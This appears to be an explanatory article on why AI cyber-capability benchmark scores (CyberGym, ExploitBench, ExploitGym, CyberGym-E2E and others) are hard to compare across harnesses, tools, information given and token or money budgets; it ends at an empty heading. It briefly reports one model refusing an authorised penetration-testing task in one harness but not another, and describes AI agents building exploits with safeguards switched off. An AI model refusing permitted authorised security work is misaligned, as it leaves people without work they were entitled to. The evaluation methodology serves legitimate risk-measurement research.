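# Comparing AI cyber-capability results between developers when tools, budgets and compute differ

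## What do AI cyber tests measure, and what can differ between them?

An AI cyber-capability test measures how well a language model, working with software tools, can find security flaws in computer programs, prove they are real, turn them into attacks, or repair them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers run such tests on their models and publish the results, often in a system card, the technical document that accompanies a release. Governments treat the results as evidence of risk, and companies use them to choose tools for securing their own code. But developers seldom run the same test in the same way, so a gap between two published results may have little to do with the models.

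### A flaw, a proof, an attack and a repair

A missing check in a program can be a vulnerability. For example, a program might store a shop's opening hours in a list of seven entries, one for each day, and print the entry that matches the number a customer types. If the programmer forgot to check that the number is between 1 and 7, typing 9 makes the program print whatever is in memory two places past the end of the list.

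A file that contains only the character 9 is a proof of concept (PoC), an input that shows the vulnerability is real. It only makes the program print nonsense or crash. But if the staff password sits in memory a little way behind the list, someone who works out which number prints it has an exploit, a working use of the flaw to do something the software should forbid. The patch is the code change that removes the flaw, here one line that rejects any number outside 1 to 7. A patch that rejected only 9 would stop the PoC but leave the flaw in place, since the next person could type 10. A patch that rejected every number would stop all attacks but make the program useless.

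### Four tasks under one headline

Headlines about AI and hacking conflate four different tasks. Each one tests an agent, which is a language model that works in steps, calling tools and reading their output until it finishes or runs out of budget.

| Task | What the agent receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The code and a way to run it, with no hint about any flaw | An input or exploit that demonstrates a real flaw |
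| Reproduction | The code and a description of a known flaw | An input that triggers that flaw |
| Exploitation | The code, a description and often an input that already triggers the flaw | An effect that the software should forbid, such as reading a secret file |
| Patching | The code and a description or PoC of the flaw | The attack stops working and the program still does its job |

Test designers fill in these rows differently. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws that companies had rewarded people for reporting. For discovery, the agent gets the code, running servers and any user logins it needs, and must write a full exploit. The grader runs the exploit on the current version and on versions that each have one known flaw fixed. The agent succeeds if the exploit works on the current version and fails on at least one fixed version, or if the exploit makes a health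 check fail, such as a check that the server is available. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) sets a lower bar for discovery, requiring only an input that crashes the program.

Difficulty also varies greatly between types of task, even for the same agent and the same flaws. Given up to three attempts, OpenAI's Codex CLI running the o3 model succeeded on 12.5% of the BountyBench discovery tasks and 90% of the patching tasks. *CyberBinGym* (2026) gives the agent two compiled versions of a program, from before and after a patch, but no source code. The strongest agent located the flaw in 88% of the 100 tasks and exploited it in 20%, and a press release could accurately report either figure.

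Exploitation is the term that most needs a definition, because tests use it for tasks of very different difficulty. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) notes that a vulnerability is "not yet an attack". Its agent is given an input that already triggers the vulnerability and must read a flag, a secret string it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. A second AI agent then checks the record of the attempt to confirm that the exploit used the intended vulnerability and no easier one. BountyBench also has an exploitation task, but the goal can be as modest as deleting another user's project, with the project's identifier supplied. The best agent on that task, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on 67.5% of instances, with up to three attempts at each. A year later, the best agent on ExploitGym, running Anthropic's far stronger Claude Mythos Preview,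 succeeded on 157 of 898 instances, about 17%.

As the shop program illustrated, a patch can pass a test against one PoC and still be faulty. *PatchBench* (2026) warns that such a patch may only suppress the crash. It may also break something that used to work.

### One CyberGym task, step by step

The system cards of several model families, among them Claude, Kimi and GLM, include CyberGym results. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. All of them come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random inputs and reports the inputs that break something.

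For each flaw, the team searched the project's history for the exact change that fixed it. This gave them the program just before and just after the patch, and the input with which OSS-Fuzz had first triggered the flaw. They then had a language model rewrite the programmer's note on the fix as a description of the flaw, without saying how it was fixed. The descriptions have a median length of 24 words, and the codebases have a median of 1,117 files and 387,491 lines.

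The agent receives the unpatched source code, the description and a script for submitting its answer, which must be a single input file. The script runs the unpatched program on each file the agent submits and returns the output, so the agent can see whether the program crashed and try again.

The CyberGym paper describes one run in which the target was a program that reads image files. The description named the faulty function and the malformed part of the file that triggers the flaw. The agent searched the source code for those words, found the function, and then found a sample image in the project's files. It installed a tool for viewing raw bytes, built a test file and submitted it, but the program did not crash. The agent added one byte and resubmitted the file, and this time the program read past the end of a block of memory, the same flaw as in the shop program but in a larger program.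 Reads past the end of this kind of block are the most common crash in CyberGym, accounting for 458 of its 1,507 tasks.

A stray read often does no visible damage, so the authors build every program with sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program with an error report when it touches memory it should not. For the final grade they run the agent's file twice. It must cause a sanitizer crash in the unpatched build, and it must cause none in the patched build. The second condition ties the crash to the flaw in the description. (For exploitation the same checks get in the way. The ExploitGym team had to rebuild its programs without them, because a program that halts at the first memory error gives an attacker nothing to build on.)

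By this rule, CyberGym scores an input that crashes both builds as a failure, even if it reveals a previously unknown flaw. Across their experiments, Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs that crashed both builds. They traced the ones that still crashed the latest versions and identified nine previously unreported flaws.

The score measures an agent's ability to reproduce a flaw that someone else has already found. The description tells the agent roughly where the flaw is, what type it is and what causes it. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by depthfirst, a security company that builds its own tests, calls this standard setting "intentionally not a novel discovery task" and observes that most published CyberGym results use it. CyberGym has four levels of help. At level 0 the agent gets only the code. Level 1, the standard setting, adds the description, level 2 adds the crash report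 from a working PoC, and level 3 adds the patch. Removing the description lowered the success rate of an agent running GPT-4.1 from about 9% to 3.5%. Even level 0 is not a pure discovery test, because the grader accepts only the one flaw on record.

Wang and colleagues call CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, a reliable proxy for real-world capability. They base this on a separate experiment in which GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 searched the current versions of 431 projects without any flaw descriptions. GPT-5 found more new flaws, and it had also reproduced more old ones at its high reasoning setting. But the experiment compared only two models, and much more evidence is needed before a reproduction score can be used to predict discoveries.

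### Agents, harnesses and attempts

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. To search a codebase or run a program, it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools, memory and retries. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenHands are all harnesses. The model and harness together form an agent, which observes the current state of its work, picks an action, carries it out and reasons about the result before picking the next. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe this loop in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, a review of 100 papers. They also criticize researchers for using "agent" inconsistently, sometimes for one model with a few tools and sometimes for a team of models with planners and critics. Two agents that run the same model may therefore differ greatly.

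Models process text in chunks called tokens, which are often shorter than a word. A token budget is the maximum number of tokens an agent may read and write in one attempt.

The number of attempts also affects the score, because a model's output is partly random and an agent may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on another. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves at least once in k attempts, so it can only rise or stay the same as k increases. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research institute's review of the public evidence on one Anthropic model, lists the scoring rule for each test it draws on. OpenAI reports pass@1 on a set of vulnerable web applications and pass@16 on its simulated networks, while Anthropic's test on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency) uses pass@8.

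### What goes into a score

A published score is the output of a function with seven inputs:

```
score = f(model version, harness and tools, information given,
          budget, safeguards, task set, grader)
```

- The model version is the exact build under test. Anthropic's Mythos Preview existed as an early checkpoint and as a much stronger version of April 2026, and Epoch AI found that some comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had used the early one.
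- Harness and tools fix what the model can do. In BountyBench some agents could only issue raw shell commands, while Claude Code and Codex CLI came with their own coding tools.
- Information given can outweigh everything else. With a PoC and a crash log in hand, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a valid patch for 82.3% of the flaws in Shi and colleagues' test; when it had to find a flaw first, it completed 19.2% of the tasks.
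- The budget is a cap on tokens, steps, money, time or attempts. CyberGym's original OpenHands runs stopped after 100 steps, those in CyberGym-E2E's main comparison after $10 or 90 minutes, and ExploitGym's after two hours.
- Safeguards are the training and filters that make a released model refuse or block risky requests. Wang and colleagues ran their main ExploitGym experiments with safeguards off, under special access programmes, so a customer with an ordinary account may see something else.
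- The task set can be a whole benchmark or a selection. OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 environments in CVE-Bench, the set of web applications mentioned above. Size matters too: for an agent that solves about half its tasks, the standard error from chance alone is some 8 percentage points on 40 independent tasks and 1.3 points on 1,507.
- The grader is the rule for success. Opus 4.5's 19.2% counts any genuine flaw that the agent found and fixed; if only the flaw on record counts, the same runs score 7.6%.

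Now suppose that developer A reports a higher score than developer B. Write c for the six inputs other than the model. The gap between the two scores then splits into two parts:

```
f(A, c_A) − f(B, c_B) = [f(A, c_A) − f(B, c_A)] + [f(B, c_A) − f(B, c_B)]
```

The first bracket is the difference between the models under A's conditions. The second is the change in model B's score when it is tested under A's conditions instead of B's. If the conditions match, the second bracket is zero and the gap comes from the models, apart from chance. If they differ, readers know only the sum, and B's model might do as well as A's or better in A's set-up, which can only be checked by running it there. Even a matched comparison may not hold under other conditions, because the first bracket can vary with c. One model may lead with a small budget and trail with a large one.

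A chart can hide differences in how models were tested. A figure in *Feyospace-v1* (2026) ranks models by their success on all 1,507 CyberGym tasks. The open models all ran in one set-up with Claude Code, while the closed models' scores are those their developers reported. Readers can compare the open models with one another on fairly even terms, but a closed model's score also reflects the harness and budget its developer chose.

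### Models, systems and campaigns

Which inputs have to match depends on the comparison. A developer testing whether its new model is more dangerous than its last one should vary only the model, and it can hold the other six inputs fixed because it controls all of them. A government comparing the models of two rival developers needs the same six inputs to match but has very little control over them.

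A company choosing a security tool, by contrast, will always use the model with a harness, so the harness is part of the product and there is no reason to equalise it. The buyer should compare complete systems, holding fixed the code under examination, the information supplied, the price and the rule for success. Many apparent rankings of models are actually comparisons of complete systems. In ExploitGym, Anthropic's models ran in Claude Code, OpenAI's in Codex CLI and Google's in Gemini CLI, and Wang and colleagues describe the winners as combinations of model and harness.

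Results also come from campaigns, in which an organisation pays for a system to search a large amount of software and people check what it finds. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave companies access to Mythos Preview to secure their own code, with up to $100 million in usage credits. Recorded vulnerabilities at a group of notable organisations rose steeply at about the same time. Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending, and it judges the evidence for a leap in discovery much weaker than the evidence for a leap in exploit development. Campaigns are still useful to a government that wants to know how many flaws a national programme could clear in a few months, provided that the organisers publish what they spent and how much code they searched.

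## Should every model get the same tools, or each its own best setup?

Every model needs a harness, so a tester comparing two developers' models can either use one common harness or give each model the harness that gets the most out of it. Two exploit benchmarks published in May 2026 took different approaches. ExploitGym ran each model in its own developer's harness. ExploitBench ran every model in the same one, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, an Anthropic post by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026).

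Claude Mythos Preview beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on both ExploitGym and ExploitBench, but by very different margins. On ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues counted 157 working exploits for Mythos Preview and 120 for GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, in the common harness, Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing through 18 of 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 did so through none. The harness may not explain why the ExploitGym result was closer, because the tests also differ in their target programs, time limits and defences (ExploitGym switched the usual ones off). Measuring the harness's effect on scores would require a test that changes only the harness.

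### One harness for every model

The argument for a common harness is that when two models get the same prompt and tools, a model can't score higher just because its developer built a better product around it. Testers can also run next year's model in the same harness and compare its results with this year's.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives every model the same tools. It tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and supplied the patch for each flaw. The six tools let a model get the instructions, run shell commands, list files, read files, write files, and submit an attempt to the grader. Each model had three attempts per flaw, and an attempt ended after 300 turns, where a turn was one round of thinking plus one tool call.

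The grader looks for 16 capabilities, which Lee and Brumley arrange in five tiers:

- Tier 5: the agent's input runs the faulty lines of code.
- Tier 4: it triggers the flaw, for example by crashing the program.
- Tier 3: it gains controlled access to memory inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area that holds a web page's objects.
- Tier 2: it reads or writes memory outside the sandbox.
- Tier 1: it takes control of the program, and at the very top runs code of its own choosing.

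A shared harness may suit one model better than another, so Lee and Brumley's claim that any difference between models in ExploitBench's harness is "directly attributable to the model, not the harness" is too strong. The harness cuts the output of every command at 2,000 characters, stops commands after 60 seconds, prompts the agent to make many tool calls in parallel, and does not condense the record of a long attempt. These choices are reasonable, but they put a model trained to rely on automatic summaries at a disadvantage that another model may not share.

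### Each model in its best harness

The argument for giving each model its own best setup is that criminals and security teams will use whatever works. When a developer is deciding whether a release is dangerous, a low score in a plain harness is therefore weak evidence of safety if people can download a better harness for free.

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) found in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that a simple harness can hide much of what a model can do. They had several AI agents and ten human professionals test a university's live network of about 8,000 machines, and scored each finding for difficulty and severity. GPT-5 scored 19.4 in CyAgent, a simple research harness, 38.6 in Codex, and 53.2 in ARTEMIS, the team's own harness, in which a supervising agent directs other agents. GPT-5 finished below all ten professionals when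 it ran in CyAgent, but ahead of five of them when it ran in ARTEMIS.

Running time explains part of this difference. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after just under two hours, while the team counted ten hours of ARTEMIS's work. But a harness is partly meant to keep a model working, so it would be odd to adjust for the extra time. The harness's effect also depends on the task. On Cybench, a set of 40 self-contained hacking puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference of about one puzzle, which Lin and colleagues attribute to chance.

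There are three objections to the best-harness design, and I find the last the most serious... 

A best-harness score credits the model with its developer's engineering, and developers do not all spend the same effort on it.

No one knows which harness is best, either. ExploitGym used the harnesses that developers recommend, which may not be the best ones. In the university study, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4 refused the task and found nothing, yet the same model worked without refusals as part of ARTEMIS.

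The most serious problem with giving each model its own best setup is that the best result rises with the number of setups tried. ExploitBench has a variant in which the harness sends the agent automatic reminders, called nudges. Mythos Preview ran its own code by exploiting 18 of the 41 flaws without nudges and 16 with them, and Cheng and colleagues combine the two lists to report a total of 21. Only 13 flaws are on both lists, so the higher total is partly due to the model having six attempts at each flaw instead of three. Epoch AI similarly uses the better of the two variants for each flaw in its index of cyber capability. This is a fair way to estimate the most a model can do, provided that every model gets the same number of tries.

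### How a ranking can reverse

In a hypothetical example, developers A and B each have a model and a harness, and a tester runs all four combinations of model and harness on the same 100 tasks.

| Tasks solved | Harness P (from developer A) | Harness Q (from developer B) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 45 |
| Model B | 50 | 65 |

When both models use harness P, model A wins by 10 points. When both use harness Q, model B wins by 20. When each uses its own developer's harness, B wins by 5, 65 to 60, and these are the scores the developers would publish.

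The formula from the previous section can split that published gap in two ways:

```
A in P − B in Q = (A in P − B in P) + (B in P − B in Q) = 10 − 15 = −5
A in P − B in Q = (A in P − A in Q) + (A in Q − B in Q) = 15 − 20 = −5
```

Model A leads by 10 tasks in harness P and trails by 20 in the other harness, so which model is better depends on the harness. Statisticians call this an interaction, and its size here is 30 tasks, the difference between a lead of 10 and a deficit of 20. If model B had solved 80 tasks in harness P, it would lead by 20 in both harnesses. The interaction would then be zero, and one common harness would be enough. The fairness of a common harness therefore depends on how large interactions are in practice.

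A change of setup can be enough to reverse a ranking. In the university study, Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5 by 23.6 to 19.4 when both ran in CyAgent, but GPT-5 won by 38.6 to 0 when each ran in its developer's own harness. However, the reversal comes from a refusal by Claude, and the CyAgent lead is small and comes from a single run of each model. ExploitBench is a better test.

### ExploitBench with nudges, without them, and in Codex

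The nudges are messages that the harness inserts while the agent works. They prompt the agent to submit what it has after 50 turns without a submission, to consolidate once it has used three quarters of its turns, and to carry on if it stops early. Lee and Brumley ran all nine models with and without nudges, and also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex. For each model, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which it reached each level in at least one of three attempts.

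| Model and set-up | Memory access inside the sandbox | Running its own code | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, plain | 35 | 18 | $204 |
| Mythos Preview, nudges | 37 | 16 | $299 |
| GPT-5.5, plain | 13 | 0 | $51 |
| GPT-5.5, nudges | 22 | 0 | $67 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 20 | 1 | $10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain | 16 | 0 | $28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, nudges | 8 | 0 | $20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, plain | 12 | 0 | $30 |
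| Claude Opus 4.7, nudges | 12 | 0 | $46 |

In the plain harness, Gemini 3.1 Pro got inside the sandbox's memory on more flaws than GPT-5.5 did. With a few automatic messages added to nudge the models, and the tools, flaws and turn limit unchanged, it fell far behind. Part of the reason is that failures in the connection to the model, which cut attempts short, roughly tripled. But Opus 4.7 had no such trouble, and it still went from nearly tying GPT-5.5 (12 flaws to 13) to trailing it clearly (12 to 22).

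The scores reported in the press are harder to interpret. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives averages out of 16: 9.90 for Mythos Preview with nudges and 9.55 without, 5.51 for GPT-5.5, and 4.30 for GPT-5.5 through Codex without nudges. It mistakenly describes the nudges as human hints, though no human takes part. The averages come from the benchmark's website, while the paper counts flaws by tier.

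A reader could easily conclude that Codex made GPT-5.5 worse, dragging it from 5.51 to 4.30. The leaderboard that Lee and Brumley publish points the other way. It lists GPT-5.5 in four set-ups:

| GPT-5.5 on the leaderboard | Without nudges | With nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Common harness | 29% | 34% |
| Codex | 33% | 41% |

Codex helped in both columns. The 5.51 almost certainly belongs to Codex with nudges, because The Decoder pairs it with two flaws on which GPT-5.5 reached the top tier, and only that set-up reached it on two. The drop to 4.30 is then the effect of removing the nudges. (The percentages are on a different scale from the averages. Mythos Preview's 9.55 out of 16 would be 60%, but the leaderboard shows 68%.)

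Codex also narrows the gap between the two models. Mythos Preview leads by 68% to 29% in the plain common harness, and by 69% to 41% when each model gets its best set-up on the leaderboard. The comparison is still uneven because nobody ran Mythos Preview in Claude Code for this test, and it might have done better there. No choice among these set-ups would put GPT-5.5 ahead, since Mythos Preview's worst result, 68%, is well above GPT-5.5's best, 41%.

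The choice of setup also affects cost. The Decoder reports about $36,428 for 122 attempts by Mythos Preview and $3,075 for 123 attempts by GPT-5.5 in Codex, a twelvefold difference. The Mythos Preview total comes to $299 an attempt, which matches the paper's figure for runs with nudges. The leaderboard's costs are estimates, according to its notes, not billed amounts. For Mythos Preview, nudges raised the cost per attempt by nearly half and the average score by 0.35. For GPT-5.5, moving from the plain harness to Codex cut the cost by four fifths and raised the number of flaws at the sandbox level from 13 to 20. Lee and Brumley credit Codex's prompts, its handling of long records and its tendency to stop early. A buyer who looked only at results from the common harness would badly overestimate what GPT-5.5 costs to use.

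Two accounts of who ran the test also contradict each other as written. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and passed the transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified the results. Lee and Brumley write that they alone conducted all the experiments and that Anthropic only supplied credits. Both accounts may describe honest work, but a reader who relies on the harness being identical would want to know who operated it.

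### Which tools and information have to match

Two agents in the same harness can still face different tests if one has a debugger or a hint that the other lacks. A fair comparison requires settling at least seven things.

| Item | What to hold fixed | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Whether the agent gets it, in which version, and with how much of the project's history | ExploitBench includes the history up to the fix, and many fixes come with a test that partly triggers the flaw |
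| Debuggers | Which ones, and whether they can attach to the running target | The agent can see why an attempt failed |
| Fuzzers | Whether the agent may run them, and for how long | A fuzzer first triggered every flaw in CyberGym, so running one may replace some of the reasoning |
| Build environment | Whether the agent can change and rebuild the program | It can add its own diagnostic messages |
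| Internet | Open, filtered or closed | Known flaws often have published write-ups |
| Hints | Description, patch, crash report or the name of a faulty function | Each one removes part of the search |
| Feedback from the grader | How often the agent may submit, and what comes back | It can correct its mistakes and try again |

The clearest evidence on how much tools matter comes from *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, in which Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) tested agents on 20 Windows components available only as compiled programs. They built a specialised agent, SLYP, with 33 tools for reading compiled code, looking up how to start each component, and running proofs of concept under a debugger. They compared it with two general agents, Codex running GPT-5.4 and Claude Code running Opus 4.6, and ran SLYP on the same two models. They also tested SLYP without its tools and the general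 agents with them.

The agents had to pick out the 64 vulnerable functions among 379 and, in a separate task, write a working proof of concept for each of 40 cases.

| Agent and tools | Functions found, GPT-5.4 | Functions found, Opus 4.6 | PoCs, GPT-5.4 | PoCs, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General agent, basic tools | 61 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| General agent, plus a way to run PoCs | not tested | not tested | 13 | 13 |
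| General agent, all SLYP tools | 64 | 62 | 22 | 26 |
| SLYP, basic tools | 62 | 59 | 2 | 1 |
| SLYP, all tools | 64 | 64 | 23 | 27 |

The general agents scored zero with the basic tools because they could not compile or run a PoC to check whether it worked. The two zeros therefore don't measure the models' ability. Adding a single tool that compiles a PoC, runs it and reports the crash raised both scores from 0 to 13. With the full set, the general agents came within one case of SLYP, so nearly all of the specialised agent's advantage in writing PoCs came from tools that other agents can use. Moving from the basic tools to the full set also cut Codex's lead over Claude Code in finding vulnerable functions from 12 to 2.

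The comparison has limits that make a difference of one or two functions too small to rely on, though they don't account for a jump from 0 to 13. The basic tools are the team's approximation of what the general agents offer by default. For the search task, the team scored each component by the best of three runs. The list of 64 functions came largely from what these same agents found, with independent reports for the rest, so a flaw that every agent and every outside researcher missed doesn't lower any agent's score. There was also no time limit, and with GPT-5.4, SLYP spent about 35 minutes on each component and Codex about four.

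### Why CyberGym scores move

CyberGym scores are the most widely quoted, and the score for the same model can change. Anthropic reportedly first scored Claude Opus 4.6 at about 67%. Epoch AI later raised its entry for the model to 74% to match a note in the Opus 4.7 system card, without recording a reason for the change.

The seven-point gap between the two scores is about 105 of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks. If Anthropic tested the same build twice, chance probably doesn't explain the gap, since two runs on this many tasks should seldom differ by more than about three points. The remaining explanations are differences in the harness, the budget, the number of attempts or the grading. Any of these would make the old score a bad baseline for judging later models. A new model that scored 80% would appear to gain 13 points over the 67% score but 6 over the 74% score.

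Microsoft has reportedly scored 88.45% with a system called MDASH, against 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. This compares a system with a model. We would need to know which models MDASH uses, how many attempts it makes at each task, and what Mythos Preview would score inside it to credit Microsoft's engineering with the difference of about five points. Without those facts, the result supports a claim only about the product, not the models.

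A harness could gain several points on the benchmark without making the model any better at finding flaws. In its notes on the benchmark, Epoch AI says about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw, and it considers the prompt unclear about the rule that only the described flaw counts. It also cites Anthropic's finding that frontier models crash the program in at least 95% of tasks if any crash will do. If that is right, a model that scores 83% crashed the program through the wrong flaw in most of the tasks it failed. A harness could raise the score by reminding the agent of the rule or by checking each crash against the description. Whether this happened with Opus 4.6 or MDASH is a guess, but the possibility is a reason to report the exact prompt with the score.

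### Running both and publishing the grid

Evaluators could compromise by running both designs and publishing results for every combination of model and harness, but few do. Nie and colleagues call the field's assessment protocols "often incomparable".

ExploitBench comes closest to testing every model in every harness, with 2,337 attempts across nine models. At the paper's average costs, those attempts total roughly $108,000, more than half of it for Mythos Preview. Even so, only GPT-5.5 ran in a developer's own harness. Completing the set would mean running rival models in Codex and Claude Code. *Feyospace-v1* ran open models in Claude Code, but this may be awkward for some other models.

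A smaller design tests each model in only two harnesses, a common one and its developer's own. If a model's worse score beats every score of its rival, as happened with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the ExploitBench leaderboard, the tester can report a ranking with some confidence. If the two harnesses rank the models differently, that disagreement is the result to report, and averaging would hide it. An average also depends on which harnesses the tester includes. In the invented grid, model B has the higher average, 57.5 to 52.5, but adding a third harness that produced the same scores as P would bring both models to 55.

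Each cell also needs a record of at least the harness version, the full prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the number of set-ups tried before the reported one. Developers should tune a harness on one set of flaws and report results on another. Otherwise a best-harness score may partly measure how long the engineers spent tuning the harness on the test flaws.

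## How can token, time and money budgets be made equal?

An agent usually solves more tasks when it has more tokens, time or money, so two developers who have agreed on a harness still need to agree on a budget. If they set equal budgets in one unit, such as tokens, their agents will probably still differ in cost and running time, and the choice of unit can decide which model scores higher.

### What each unit measures

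A token budget can be applied to any language model, but the same budget can cover different amounts of text and computation. Developers split text into tokens differently, so one source file might come to 10,000 tokens for one model and 13,000 for another. A large model also does more computation per token than a small one.

Even within one run, some tokens cost far more than others. An agent typically resends the whole record of its work to the model at every turn. The provider caches that record, storing the processed text and charging less to reuse it. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a study of engineering agents, 99% of the tokens in 693 runs were input, and nearly all of that input came from the cache, so the hardware had to compute only 6% of the total.

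Some testers therefore weight tokens by type. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a test of whether agents can turn their skills into cheap software, gives each run 5 million weighted tokens. An output token counts as two, and a cached input token as a tenth. An agent with the same mix of tokens as in the engineering study could use about 30 million unweighted tokens on that budget. That is about 40% less than an unweighted cap of 50 million, although the stated budgets differ by a factor of ten.

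Limits on turns are even harder to compare. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the record and the model rereads the whole record every turn, 50 turns use about 1.3 million tokens and 250 turns use about 31 million, nearly 25 times as many. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found an even steeper rise when it converted the published turn limits for SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, into tokens. The paper's own agents had used roughly 473,000 tokens by the time a 50-turn limit would have stopped them, and 16 million by the time a 250-turn limit would have.

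Converting tokens to money puts every type of token on one scale, but the developers set the prices. List prices include a profit margin, big customers may get discounts, and a developer that tests its own model pays neither price. Prices also change. A challenge that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year, according to *When Success Rates Mislead*, a proposal from Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. The total also depends on which prices and expenses are counted. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents, averages three hosting companies' prices for each open model and leaves out the cost of the servers that run the agents' tools.

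Clock time depends on how fast the provider serves the model, which can vary with demand. Under a two-hour limit, a model that writes 100 tokens a second can write twice as much as one that writes 50. The number of arithmetic operations a model performs would be a fairer measure of efficiency, but outsiders can't calculate it without knowing the model's size, which the developers of the leading closed models don't publish.

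| Unit | Question it answers | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | What can the model do with a given amount of reading and writing? | Token sizes differ, and so does the mix of cached input, new input and output |
| Turns | What can it do in a given number of steps? | One turn may contain one short command or a long script |
| Money | What does a result cost a customer? | Margins, discounts and the date of the price list |
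| Time | How soon does the result arrive? | The provider's speed |
| Computation | What can the model do on given hardware? | Outsiders can't calculate it for closed models |

A government that wants to know what a small criminal group could afford should compare costs, while a company racing to fix a flaw before attackers find it should compare times. Testers can serve both by recording how long each attempt took, how many tokens of each type it used, and the price list they applied. Anyone can then recalculate the cost when prices change.

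An equal cap also doesn't produce equal spending. In *Beyond Success Rate*, most successful models finished well below the dollar cap, so raising it would have added little to the cost of tasks they could already solve. Most of the extra money would go to failed attempts, which run until they hit a limit.

### Two curves that cross

A capability curve plots a model's success rate against its budget. In this invented example, model A does well with few tokens and model B gains more from extra ones. If T is the budget in millions of tokens, their success rates in percent are:

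```
A(T) = 30 + 4 × log2(T)
B(T) = 10 + 8 × log2(T)
```

Each doubling of the budget adds 4 points to A's score and 8 to B's.

| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 34% | 18% | A by 16 |
| 8 million | 42% | 34% | A by 8 |
| 32 million | 50% | 50% | Tie |
| 128 million | 58% | 66% | B by 8 |

A is better at 8 million tokens but worse at 128 million, so testers who use these two budgets will report opposite results, each correct for its budget.

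If B's tokens cost half as much as A's, the price of 16 million of A's tokens buys 32 million of B's, and B scores 50% to A's 46%. With 16 million tokens each, A scores 46% to B's 42%. The curves cross at 32 million tokens when both get the same number of tokens, but at the price of 8 million of A's tokens when both get the same amount of money.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, also describes the reverse comparison, in which the tester fixes a score and compares the resources each model needs to reach it. To reach 42%, A needs 8 million tokens and B needs 16 million. To reach 58%, A needs 128 million and B needs 64 million. Fixing the score doesn't remove the problem, because which model needs fewer tokens depends on the score chosen.

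Some models gain much more from a larger budget than others. *Beyond Success Rate* ran models on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles from the university study, and then calculated which attempts would still have succeeded under a cap of $0.80 each. Removing the cap added 18.8 percentage points to Claude Opus 4.8's score but only 2.6 to GPT-5.5's, because GPT-5.5 had solved most of its puzzles for less than $0.80. GPT-5.5 had the highest score in the study, 94.1%, but the cap would have overstated its lead over Opus 4.8 by about 16 points.

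### AISI and Irregular's budget study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, worked with Irregular to measure how budgets affect AI performance on cyber tasks. They published the results in March 2026 in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

AISI and Irregular each ran models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of their own private cyber tasks. AISI let each attempt use up to 50 million tokens in total, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, AISI used compaction, which condenses the earlier record so that the agent can continue. Irregular used a similar method.

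Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. If that is 8% of the 71 puzzles that McFadyen and colleagues later analysed, it amounts to about six tasks. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, and could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field.

The success rates AISI measured rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. In AISI's example, a model might score 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

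The study has limits, most of which AISI acknowledges. The samples were too small to give precise success rates. The newer models may have done better partly because the harness suited them, though AISI thinks this isn't the full explanation because models differed even in the same type of harness. Since the tasks are private, outsiders can't check whether they resemble the tasks that matter to them.

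AISI found a similar pattern on its cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must carry out a whole chain of attacks. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%, and performance had not levelled off. However, the results at larger token budgets in such curves are less reliable than those at smaller ones. In a later chart for one of the ranges, AISI averaged 15 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million.

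### How the budget changes the measured rate of progress

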